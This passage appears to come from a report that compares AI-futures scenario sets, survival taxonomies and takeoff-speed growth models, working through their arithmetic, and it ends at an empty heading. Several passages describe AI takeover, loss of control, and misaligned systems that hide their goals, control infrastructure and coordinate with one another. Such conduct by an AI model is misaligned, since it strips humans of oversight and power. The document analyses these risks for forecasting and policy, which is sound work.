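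Writing more scenarios would not by itself show how likely each ending is. The AI Futures Project's scenarios all come from one group and rest on its belief that AI can largely automate AI research. Its tabletop exercises have the same limit. If treaties come up in many of the games, that shows how those players behave under those rules, but it is only weak evidence of how governments would behave. To estimate the chance of an ending, a forecaster would also need scenarios that start from other beliefs, including undramatic ones.

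## Scenario sets and taxonomies that try to cover the possibilities

A scenario set is a group of contrasting scenarios that planners build from one list of uncertainties, so that their plans don't rely on a single story. Shell builds such sets for energy, and Norway has used them in planning its security policy. A taxonomy of outcomes is meant to achieve the same breadth by working out which claims would have to be true for each kind of future to happen. Either method could in principle include starting beliefs that the AI Futures Project's scenarios leave out.

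### Building a set

In a method called morphological analysis, planners choose the uncertain variables that matter most, give each one a few possible values, and list every combination. They then discard combinations that contradict themselves, group similar ones, and write up a handful as stories.

An invented example with two variables shows the steps. Suppose the variables are how capable AI becomes and who directs it, with three values each. That gives nine combinations:

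| | A small group directs it | Many people direct it | It directs itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stays a limited tool | No takeoff | No takeoff | Discard |
| AI matches skilled humans | Rule by a small group | Shared human control | AI in control |
| AI far exceeds humans | Rule by a small group | Shared human control | AI in control |

A limited tool cannot run the world by itself, so the planner drops that cell and groups the other eight into four scenarios.

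The table has no separate cell for a lasting limit on AI, because neither variable records why AI stayed limited. A world that banned advanced AI would be in the top row alongside one that tried to build it and failed. The share of cells with a given outcome also doesn't measure its probability. AI is in control in two of the eight cells, or 25%, but splitting "many people" into democratic voters and a league of states would lower that share to two of eleven, or 18%, even though the world would be the same.

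Real studies have far more combinations. Convergence Analysis reviewed several, including Hua and Belfield's study of European competition law, which had 486. Hua and Belfield could not examine them all, so they tested the law against each variable separately. This misses effects that appear only when variables are combined. For example, a long wait for AGI may be better than a short one if alignment is hard, but not if it is easy. Kilian and colleagues had 14 variables and 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts about each variable and used a computer to find four clusters in the answers. The clusters show what those experts expect, so their accuracy as predictions depends on how well the experts predict.

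### Ten endings from the Centre for Future Generations

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) set out five scenarios in *Advanced AI*, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They listed 25 variables and kept the nine that seemed most relevant to policy and least dependent on one another. They turned each into a yes-or-no question. For example, can AI make AI research at least three times faster? Does anyone know a reliable way to give AI its developer's goals, even when people can no longer judge its work? Have at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, signed a binding agreement that restricts the most powerful models?

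Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. Ruling out one pair of answers to two of the questions removes a quarter of these sets, or 128. For instance, the team ruled out an escalating race between the American and Chinese governments in a world where AI cannot speed up AI research, because the governments would have less reason to race.

The Centre for Future Generations left out some plausible worlds, so a future's absence from its set doesn't mean it is unlikely. For example, it omitted worlds where powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, circulate without large-scale misuse. It said that misuse matters more to policymakers and that it wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable.

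The nine variables also left out two that bear directly on endpoints. One was whether takeoff would be sudden, with AI going from doing half of AI research to superintelligence within a month. The other was whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence and so give its owner a decisive advantage. The team treated sudden takeoff mainly as a cause of misalignment, and decisive advantage as a likely result of superintelligence. Leaving them out is reasonable if the aim is to avoid overlap, but a reader who wants to know who ends up in power would probably have kept both.

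About twenty outside experts commented on the drafts. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but the experts persuaded them that rival blocs might avoid direct conflict for a long time, so the scenario now has both endings.

| Scenario | What happens | Two endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI reaches technical limits | A Bright Winter; Decentralised Mayhem |
| Big AI | A few companies dominate with capable agents that still need supervision | The Agent Economy; Silicon Blackmail |
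| Diplomacy | A major AI incident slows development | Licensed Utopia; Unstable Pause |
| Arms Race | The American and Chinese governments compete to lead in AI | Hot War; a long standoff between blocs |
| Takeoff | AI research by AI leads to superintelligence | Loss of Control; Multipolar World |

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* simplifies the nine variables for readers to two axes: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one actor dominates or several compete. Its Plateau scenario shows how much can change without fast progress. The scenario has two versions, and AI comes nowhere near superintelligence in either. In 2027 a company called FrontierAI gambles on a training run five times larger than that of any public model. If the run disappoints, AI shares crash, and by 2029 AI is cheap, useful and fairly dull. If it succeeds, a rival soon releases the weights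 of a similar model, outsiders strip out its safeguards in December 2027, and automated hacking overwhelms small companies and local governments.

The team decided against assigning likelihoods, but one of its main conclusions is that "Non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". The scenario set cannot support this conclusion, because the team chose which scenarios to include. The conclusion depends instead on a separate argument that the spread of existing AI would be enough to change work and culture.

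### Government scenarios that stop at 2030

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials five futures to test their policies against. A 2023 version started by combining the two extremes of five uncertainties in all 32 possible ways. Analysts cut these combinations to 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The new version scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties: capability, access to AI, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation.

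| Scenario | AI in 2030 | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Cautious adoption, few job losses, defences that mostly keep up with attacks |
| Open Frontier | Beats humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Open models nearly as good as closed ones, many competitors, widespread misuse |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most humans at most cognitive tasks | Humans still involved in most work, many new jobs, shared safety standards |
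| Transformation Economy | Matches most humans at most cognitive tasks | Humans pushed out of most tasks, with the profits largely going abroad |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | An arms race, neglected safety, and AI with concealed goals |

In each of two pairs of scenarios, the level of AI is the same but the societies are very different. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, which still means AI substantially better than in 2026, but Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier scores 2. The scenarios leave out any action by the British government, so officials can add a policy and ask what it would change. Like the Centre for Future Generations, the office does not estimate likelihoods.

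The scenarios end in 2030, before they reach an endpoint. At the end of Take-Off, misaligned systems have significant control over critical infrastructure and can coordinate with one another. They could later seize power, get caught or strike a bargain. Slow Burn appears to have no takeoff, but its outlook to 2040 includes the risk that a new kind of AI could bring sudden breakthroughs after the slowdown, when institutions are unprepared. Slow Burn is compatible with all six endpoints.

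*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) is a comparable exercise published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its four scenarios differ mainly in AI capability: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each scenario has two variants, and the eight variants include AI that cannot durably learn anything new on the job and superintelligence. Hobbs and colleagues score AI on nine abilities, from language to robotics, and check the scenarios against trends. If progress continues at its recent rate, AI in mid-2030 could succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 days.

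In the accelerating scenario, each doubling in the length of these tasks comes 10% faster than the one before. If that means each takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite period, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10. Starting from a doubling time of seven months, task length would become infinite after 70 months, or just under six years. The assumption may be good enough for forecasts up to 2030, but it can't give sensible forecasts for the years after that.

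Most of the experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted expected progress to slow or continue, and all thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some expected slow progress until 2030 but AI at or above human level in later decades, so they would choose one of the slower scenarios for 2030 even though they expected dramatic change eventually.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, avoid the short horizon by asking about the next few thousand years. They begin with an argument for doom that has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. People survive only if one of the premises is false. The three philosophers describe two ways for each premise to fail:

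- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, and AI never becomes powerful enough.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make AI powerful enough.
- Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful but has no goal that would lead it to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: some powerful AI does have such a goal, but people reliably detect and disable it.

Destruction here includes extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It does not include AI merely holding political power.

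Each story faces its own difficulties. AI might reach a technical plateau because intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities that nobody can scale up together, in which case "superintelligence" makes little sense. Cappelen and his co-authors answer that the danger does not require superintelligence, since millions of human-level AIs in charge of the economy and weapons might be enough. They add that a shortage of training data might hold AI back for decades but is unlikely to do so for millennia.

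A ban would require people to agree that AI is dangerous, give up its profits and trust their rivals to do the same. A bad accident could help people agree and trust each other, as the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 turned many Americans against nuclear power. But large accidents are rare, and small ones persuade few people. Cars, for example, kill more than a million people a year, and no country has banned them. The paper accepts that safety work that prevents accidents may also prevent the one that would have led to a ban.

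Alignment could succeed even if AI were indifferent to humanity rather than loving it, but that indifference may not last. If a superintelligent AI flew off into space and left people alone, companies would build another one that stayed. They want AI workers that advance their interests against those of other firms, and such workers would compete with people for resources and control.

Oversight has to work nearly perfectly, because small risks accumulate. To have a 90% chance of getting through 3,000 years, people would have to keep the average yearly risk below about 1 in 28,000. AI could help make AI safer, but safety would sometimes fall behind, and a few bad periods could be enough to cause a failure. Developers with a perfectly safe system would also be tempted to give up a little safety for a lot more power.

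The long horizon accounts for much of this pessimism. Hardly any human arrangement has lasted 3,000 years, so any story that requires one to last that long will seem doubtful. Over a single century, the same 90% chance would require a yearly risk below about 1 in 950, which is still demanding but much closer to what engineers achieve elsewhere.

### From four stories to a probability

The taxonomy can also be used to estimate the chance that humanity is destroyed. That happens only if all four stories fail, so Cappelen and colleagues multiply the probabilities that each story fails given that the earlier ones have failed. They take the stories in the order technical plateau, ban, alignment, and oversight. The table gives the chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones have failed.

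| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

For the believer in alignment, for instance, the calculation is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216. Two of the paper's figures are wrong. It gives a forecaster who puts each story between 5% and 25% a range of roughly 24% to 81% for destruction, but the lower figure should be 0.75⁴, or about 32%. It also reports that the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times more likely than the pessimist does, but that is the ratio between their chances of destruction. Their chances of survival differ by a factor of about three.

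The philosophers conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, at least about 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance would still need 75% confidence that alignment or oversight will work if neither plateau happens to get down to 5%. The philosophers think the confidence needed to get far below that is unreasonable. Their arithmetic is right, but 80% and 75% are not outlandish numbers, and the conclusion depends on how strong the reader finds the objections to each story.

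The multiplication does not require the four stories to be independent, provided that each probability really is conditional on the earlier failures. In practice people tend to judge each story on its own, and then independence matters a great deal. Suppose that AI's goals are either easy or hard to read, with a 50% chance of each. If they are easy to read, alignment and oversight each succeed 90% of the time, and if they are hard to read, 10% of the time. Each then has a 50% chance overall, and a forecaster who treats them as independent puts the chance that both fail at 25%. The true figure is

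0.5 × (0.1 × 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.9) = 41%.

With even odds for the two plateaus, the chance of destruction rises from 6.25% to 10.25%. According to the paper, some of the same problems threaten both alignment and oversight, so an error of this kind is likely. Dependence can also lower this chance. If governments never ban AI because it has caused no serious accidents, the lack of a ban is some evidence that alignment is going well.

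Even odds are not a neutral starting point either, because the result depends a good deal on how the taxonomy divides up the possibilities. A forecaster who combined alignment and oversight into one story, "people handle powerful AI safely", and gave it 50% would get 12.5% instead of 6.25%. Splitting bans into treaties and taboos instead, with 50% for each, would give about 3%. The taxonomy still helps people find where they disagree.

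### How the lists compare

*Five Worlds of AI*, which the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak published in 2023, divides possible futures by whether AI progress fizzles out, whether civilisation stays recognisable, and whether the result is good or bad. If progress fizzles out, the world is AI-Fizzle. If civilisation stays recognisable, the world is either Futurama, where AI mostly improves life, or AI-Dystopia, where it mostly serves oppression and inequality. If civilisation changes beyond recognition, the world is either Singularia, a kind of utopia, or Paperclipalypse, where AI destroys humanity. The survival stories group Futurama with AI-Dystopia because people survive in both, while *Five Worlds of AI* does not separate the different ways of surviving.

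| Endpoint | Centre for Future Generations | Government Office for Science | Cappelen and colleagues | *Five Worlds of AI* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Loss of Control | Take-Off may lead here | Destruction, but also some survival | Paperclipalypse |
| Rule by a small group | Silicon Blackmail comes close | None | Survival, with no story of its own | AI-Dystopia |
| Gradual disempowerment | None | Transformation Economy may lead here | Destruction or survival, depending on how much freedom people keep | AI-Dystopia, in part |
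| Shared human control | Licensed Utopia comes closest | Augmented Growth may lead here | Alignment or oversight | Futurama; perhaps Singularia |
| A lasting limit on AI | None; Unstable Pause gives way to renewed competition | None | Cultural plateau | None |
| No takeoff | Both Plateau endings, as of 2029 | Slow Burn and Open Frontier, as of 2030 | Technical plateau | AI-Fizzle |

All four lists include a world where AI progress levels off and one where people lose control of AI or may soon lose it. The OECD scenarios cover a similar range of capability but do not describe who holds power. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the people involved know one another's work. Hobbs and Docherty commented on the Centre for Future Generations' drafts, as did Kokotajlo and Lifland of *AI 2027*. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, helped produce the British scenarios,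 and one of its researchers contributed to the OECD paper.

The lists are weakest on the endpoints where people survive but lose power. In one version of the alignment story, AI seizes the Earth and keeps humanity in something like a wildlife refuge. The paper concedes that this would not be survival on some definitions, and it counts as an AI takeover in the list of six endpoints. Someone could therefore accept the paper's 6.25% for destruction and still think takeover much more likely. A dictator who ruled through obedient AI would also count as a success for alignment, so long as people kept some freedom in their own lives. None of the lists gives much space to the view of AI as a normal technology, in which very capable systems spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

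### A cloud instead of a set of paths

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI and economics, doubts that scenarios are a good way to think about the future. He pictures the future as a cloud of possibilities that becomes harder to map the further ahead one looks. He thinks detailed scenarios become less meaningful over longer periods and can mislead, because they make the writer seem confident in one model of events. Defenders of scenarios replied that they also see a wide range of possibilities, and that they write stories partly because people reason better about something specific.

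A set of scenarios partly answers Barnett's objection, since someone who publishes five contrasting futures does not appear certain of any one. But five scenarios do not show how probability is distributed across the range of possible futures, which is what a forecaster of endpoints most wants to know.

These sets are meant mainly for testing policies, which does not require agreement on how likely each scenario is. Better defences against cyberattack, for instance, would help in both Slow Burn and Take-Off. But the test can mislead if the set leaves out important possibilities. In the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, powerful open-weight models appear only alongside misuse, so a ban on them would look better than it should because the set has no scenario where they do mainly good.

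Many important policies help in some scenarios and are wasted in others, so planners still need some idea of how likely each scenario is, though a rough one may be enough. Suppose that preparing for Take-Off costs one unit whether or not it occurs, and saves twenty if it does. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of Take-Off is above 5%. Officials who disagree over whether the chance is 10% or 40% can still agree to prepare, but if some of them think it is 1%, they have to resolve that disagreement first.

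## Mathematical models of how fast takeoff would go

Economists and forecasters have tried to estimate how likely a fast takeoff is using growth models, since officials need such an estimate to decide whether preparing for one is worthwhile. They use these models to quantify the feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, and to calculate whether the extra research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Most of the models share the same basic mathematics and differ mainly in their numerical inputs.

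### The feedback equation

Suppose a company has fully automated its AI research and its supply of chips stays fixed. Let S be the level of its AI software, meaning everything except the chips, including algorithms, training data and fine-tuning methods. S starts at 1. Software at level 2 is as useful as having twice as many copies of the original AI.

Better software multiplies the research that the company gets done by S^a, where a measures how strongly better AI adds to research. With a = 0.3, for instance, doubling S makes research about 23% faster. But each advance also makes the next one harder to find, which divides progress by S^b. If g₀ is the growth rate at the start, software grows at the proportional rate

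growth rate of S = g₀ × S^a ÷ S^b = g₀ × S^(a − b).

Researchers usually call the ratio a/b "r". Growth accelerates if r is above 1, stays exponential if r equals 1, and slows if r is below 1.

Most technologies have no equivalent of *a*, because they don't help improve themselves. A better tractor, for example, does not help design the next one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has required ever more researchers. AI might escape this pattern because it could supply the researchers itself.

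An invented example shows how much depends on a − b. Let software start by growing fourfold a year, so that g₀ is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. When a and b differ, the solution of the equation is

S(t) = [1 − (a − b) × g₀ × t]^(−1/(a − b)).

If a − b is 0.2, the expression in brackets reaches zero after 1 ÷ (0.2 × 1.39) ≈ 3.6 years, and S becomes infinite.

| Time | a − b = +0.2 | a − b = 0 | a − b = −0.2 |
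|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.1 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 2 years | 57 | 16 | 9.1 |
| 3 years | 7,400 | 64 | 21 |
| 3.6 years | Infinite | 148 | 32 |

After one year, the three cases are so close that ordinary measurement error could hide the differences between them. Software also keeps improving even when growth slows, and software that is 32 times better could change a great deal.

S becomes infinite because each doubling takes only 87% as long as the one before. The first takes 5.6 months, and infinitely many fit into 3.6 years, as they did with the shrinking doubling times in the OECD's accelerating scenario. Real software can't improve forever, because a fixed set of chips performs a limited number of operations per second and any task needs some minimum amount of computation. Long before improvements ran out, the equation would imply a doubling every hour, and nobody can train and test a new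 model that quickly. The equation therefore stops describing real software before S becomes infinite. The acceleration could still be large, since software in this example improves 7,400-fold in the first three years, and a limit would prevent that only if it were fairly close.

The value of r shows whether growth accelerates but not how quickly. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, r is 1.5. It is also 1.5 if a is 0.3 and b is 0.2, but a − b is then half as large and S takes twice as long to become infinite.

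### The AI Futures Model

The team behind *AI 2027* has since built this feedback into a larger simulation that starts before AI has automated research. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published at the end of December, simulates progress through five milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Writes code well enough that a company would rather lose all its human coders than stop using AI for coding |
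| Superhuman AI Researcher | Also matches the best human researcher's judgement, so it can do all AI research |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceeds the company's best researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | At least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

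The model estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive by extending a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR tracks the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. The team adjusts the trend for slower growth in chips and staff, for the help that AI already gives researchers, and for the possibility that longer tasks become easier to master. The resulting date is three to five years later than in the team's earlier model, mainly because the new model predicts that AI will speed up research less before coding is fully automated.

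After that milestone, the important quantity is research taste, the team's term for the ability to choose promising directions, pick the right experiments and learn from the results. A company with unlimited coders soon has more experiments than its chips can run, so further improvements in coding help less and less, while better taste gets more out of each experiment. The fastest takeoffs in the model mostly come from what the team calls a taste-only singularity, in which improvements in taste alone make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. This happens when a is greater than b, where a now depends on how quickly taste improves.

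With the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, taste improves slightly too slowly for doublings to get shorter. In the median case, r is about 0.8 and each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before. But the settings are uncertain, and doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations. In 17%, they shorten at least as sharply as in the team's earlier model for *AI 2027*, where each took roughly 70% as long as the last. The team estimated how fast taste improves from how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures, which may be a poor guide to how quickly it will get better at choosing experiments.

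A takeoff can still be fairly fast without a taste-only singularity, because the simulated company keeps acquiring chips. With Lifland's settings, the passage from Automated Coder to superintelligence takes less than a year in 26% of simulations and less than three years in 43%. He raised these figures to 30% and 60% for his own forecast because AI might also automate chip design and production, which the simulation leaves out, and because companies with abundant AI labour could move to research that needs fewer experiments. Both reasons are sensible, but without this adjustment the probability of a takeoff in under three years is below 50%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also moved his forecast towards faster takeoffs, trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on dates because so few people have studied takeoff speed.

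Simulations that reach superhuman coding earlier also tend to have faster takeoffs. Among those that reach it in 2027, 35% have feedback stronger than the median of the *AI 2027* model, about twice the share among all simulations. This is partly because the team assumed that coding and taste tend to improve quickly together. Kokotajlo is unsure that the connection holds, because if the decisive methods arrive late, companies will by then have accumulated enormous numbers of chips, and takeoff could be extremely fast.

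### How much progress could software alone produce?

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) study a narrower question with a model much closer to the equation above. Their model starts when AI has fully automated AI research and holds the supply of chips constant. They use it to ask how much progress would come from software alone.

Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. That gives 900 times as much research labour but far less than 900 times as much progress, because experiments still need chips and researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work. Their equation gives a 15-fold speedup in software progress. A survey of five AI researchers implies a 10-fold speedup when they estimate the total directly and 28-fold when they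 estimate each source of speedup separately. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is lower, at 8-fold, because weaker AI will already have made many of the easy improvements by then.

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
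| a, the number of times research speed doubles when AI labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The estimate of 1.2 for r depends heavily on judgement. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that in computer vision the efficiency of training doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of research effort. Davidson and Houlden double this to 2.8, because a company can use more efficient training to make its AI more capable as well as cheaper. They raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. Then they lower it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get ever larger machines that offer new easy gains, and to 1.2 because the remaining ideas will be harder by 2030. Each step is reasoned, but most move r by much more than the 0.2 that separates the final estimate from the critical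 value of 1. Making one upward adjustment slightly smaller could therefore bring r below 1, which would mean that progress slows down.

Davidson and Houlden allow for this by simulating many values between 0.4 and 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About 58% of those values are above 1, which is why they put the chance of accelerating progress at roughly 60%.

Their simulations give about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress, at the recent rate, would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that ten years would. The chances of fitting the same amounts of progress into four months are about 40% and 10%, respectively. Progress here includes the contribution of chips, which they take to be half the total, so three years of progress requires six years' worth of software improvement. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. They think compressing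 thirty years of progress into one would take a major change in how AI works. The pace in *AI 2027* is close to the fastest fifth of their simulations.

Putting the median values into their equation shows that the median case needs hardly any runaway growth. They assume that software now doubles every three months, so an eightfold speedup means a doubling every 11 days. The feedback shortens this to just under 10 days, but after about eight doublings r falls below 1 and progress begins to slow. By the end of the year software has doubled about 26 times, or a little over three years of overall progress. A constant 11-day doubling time would have produced four years of progress. In this case the initial jump therefore accounts for all the speed, and whether r exceeds 1 matters much less than it appears to. It matters more for the dramatic outcomes, which need both a high r and distant limits.

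The distance to those limits is the least certain number. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the human brain learns with about a ten-thousandth of the computation needed to train the first AI that automates research. They then estimate how far a learning system could improve on the brain, for instance by studying better-chosen data for longer than a human lifetime. Allowing for error in both steps, they arrive at between 6 and 16 further tenfold improvements in efficiency. Even the low end would far exceed any gain in the historical record they cite, where training efficiency for GPT-2 improved about a hundredfold in three years. In a LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of the authors accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulated range, and that a wider range would put more probability on very large explosions.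 A wider range would also include much closer limits, which would make small explosions more likely.

### The compute-bottleneck objection

Perhaps no amount of thinking can replace experiments. AI researchers rarely know in advance whether an idea will work, so they have to train models to find out, which takes chips. A company with 900 times the labour but the same chips would then have a long queue of untested ideas.

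How serious this is depends on how easily labour can substitute for computing power. Davidson and Houlden multiply the square root of labour by the square root of computing power, so 900 times the labour gives 30 times the research input, before any deduction for duplicated work. Under this formula labour can always make up for missing experiments if there is enough of it. Suppose instead, to take an invented alternative, that research input is

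2 ÷ (1/labour + 1/computing power),

with both starting at 1. Then 900 times the labour gives barely twice the research input, and infinite labour would give exactly twice. Once labour was plentiful, a would fall towards zero and the feedback would stop.

Nobody knows which formula is more accurate. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the results as inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for the final training of released models. This suggests that experiments matter a good deal, though it doesn't show how well a company could manage with fewer.

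One reply comes from researchers interviewed by the *AI 2027* team, who guessed that with a tenth of the computing power, their progress would slow by only 40%, according to Davidson and Houlden. If they are right, people can adapt to scarce computing power by running smaller experiments and choosing them more carefully. But each AI researcher in an automated laboratory would have a far smaller share than a tenth, and methods that work at a tenth may fail well before computing power becomes that scarce.

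Another reply is that the supply of chips would not stay fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) adds two further feedback loops, in which advances in one field of research help others and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity, the point at which the feedback equation goes to infinity, within six years. According to the paper, bottlenecks do not overturn this result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Much of the dispute is about that condition, since the objectors doubt that the last and hardest tasks would be automated so quickly. The six years also start from a level of automation that no company has reached, so the result is not a forecast of when a singularity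 will happen.

The economist Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), that limits on working in parallel could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research. This bottleneck would remain even with plenty of chips. In Davidson and Houlden's equation, making every researcher think 30 times faster speeds up progress 5.5-fold, but employing 30 times as many researchers speeds it up only 2.8-fold. An explosion that mainly adds more copies would therefore be slower than one that makes each copy think faster.

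The most technical version of the objection is that recent advances in algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones, for which Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Hans Gundlach and others. In the extreme case, an algorithm is useless until a company has enough chips, and automated researchers with a fixed supply would soon run out of improvements they could use. But researchers may have found algorithms of this kind because their employers kept buying chips. With a fixed supply, they would have had a strong reason to look for other kinds. The historical evidence all comes from years of rapid growth in computing power, so it cannot show what would happen without that growth.

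### Has the feedback become self-sustaining?

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, try to measure where the feedback loop stands now. They ask whether AI progress would accelerate even if the number of human researchers, the supply of chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It is a stricter test than whether AI speeds up research at all, which it already does. Even complete automation of research would not guarantee it, because new advances might become too hard to find, or data or chips might run short. Their condition for it is equivalent to r being above 1, and they break r into three quantities that somebody could measure:

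r = return to research × extra research per point of AI capability × points of capability gained from better algorithms.

The return to research is the rate at which algorithms improve divided by the rate at which research effort grows. Both have recently grown about threefold a year, so the paper sets the return at 1. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimates that a 1% improvement in algorithms is worth about 0.065 points on the index, so the last quantity is 6.5. For r to exceed 1, each extra point must raise research productivity by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, made its research about 15% more productive.

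The actual figure seems to be lower. Scores rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.8. At the start of this period, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain, which over 16 points is about 9% a point. That makes r about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

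This is consistent with Davidson and Houlden's 1.2, which applies after AI has taken over all of the research. While people still do much of the work, better AI adds less to it, so *a* is smaller.

The conclusion is also less certain than comparing 9% with 15% suggests. Cunningham and colleagues mention another estimate, in which algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. That change alone would raise r to about 1.2, and the acceleration would already be self-sustaining. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and if staff are only twice as productive, r is about 0.3. The 9% is an average over the whole period. If the gain per point had risen steadily from zero, it would now be about 17%, just above the 15% threshold. In a note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill called an earlier version of these estimates "very loose" and wrote that they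 could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Companies could narrow the range considerably by publishing how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for spending on AI labour, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The AI Futures Project is moving towards similar evidence. Kokotajlo wrote in the post introducing its model that he would rather extend a trend in measured productivity gains than one in task length, and the project's August 2026 update added forecasting methods that use productivity gains and revenue.

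Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be short or narrow. For example, if training a model has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, total efficiency can at most double before the acceleration ends. AI may also become superhuman at tasks with quick, clear tests of success, such as making code run faster, while improving slowly at work that is hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration like this is more likely in the near term than a broad one. That is a problem for the last two milestones of the AI Futures Model, which concern nearly all cognitive tasks, because the AI Futures Model describes its step from research ability to general ability as very rough.

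### From speed to control

These models forecast dates and levels of capability, but they have no variables for what an AI system wants, who gives it orders or whether a government can stop it. Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses to check that the AI is safe, so their model cannot produce a lasting limit on AI, whatever parameter values they choose. Software in their model eventually settles at its ceiling, which is therefore an attractor in the mathematical sense, but a world with the best possible software could be a dictatorship or a democracy. Nearly everyone dies in only one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, although the two reach superintelligence just four months apart.

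People who draw conclusions about endings from takeoff speed usually also assume, often without saying so, that a large enough lead in AI capability turns into decisive power before anyone else can catch up or intervene. The feedback equation shows why such leads might grow. Suppose one company in the invented example is three months behind another. If a − b is zero, the leader's software is always 1.4 times as good as the follower's. If a − b is 0.2, it is 1.6 times as good after one year, 5.6 times after three years, and about 400 times after three and a half, although the follower is still only three months behind. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill could open up large gaps in power.

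Whether software 400 times as good would let its owner overrule an army, a court or a rival with nuclear weapons depends on factories, laws and weapons, not on r. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill accordingly discuss the distribution of power separately from speed and limits in *Three types of intelligence explosion*. Even if software that good were enough to overrule them all, who ended up with the power would depend on the AI's goals. A small group would rule if the leading company's AI obeyed its owners, and the AI itself would take over if it had other goals. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require any company to have a lead, so it would remain possible even if r were well below 1.

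## Attractors and tipping points: the mathematics and its use for AI futures

Dynamical-systems theory is the mathematics of how things change over time under fixed rules. It can show where a process ends up, whether different starting points lead to the same ending, and how fast the process moves. Climate scientists use it to study tipping points. Some writers on AI have borrowed its vocabulary to describe possible endings of takeoff, and a few of them have also written equations.

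### One equation with two endings

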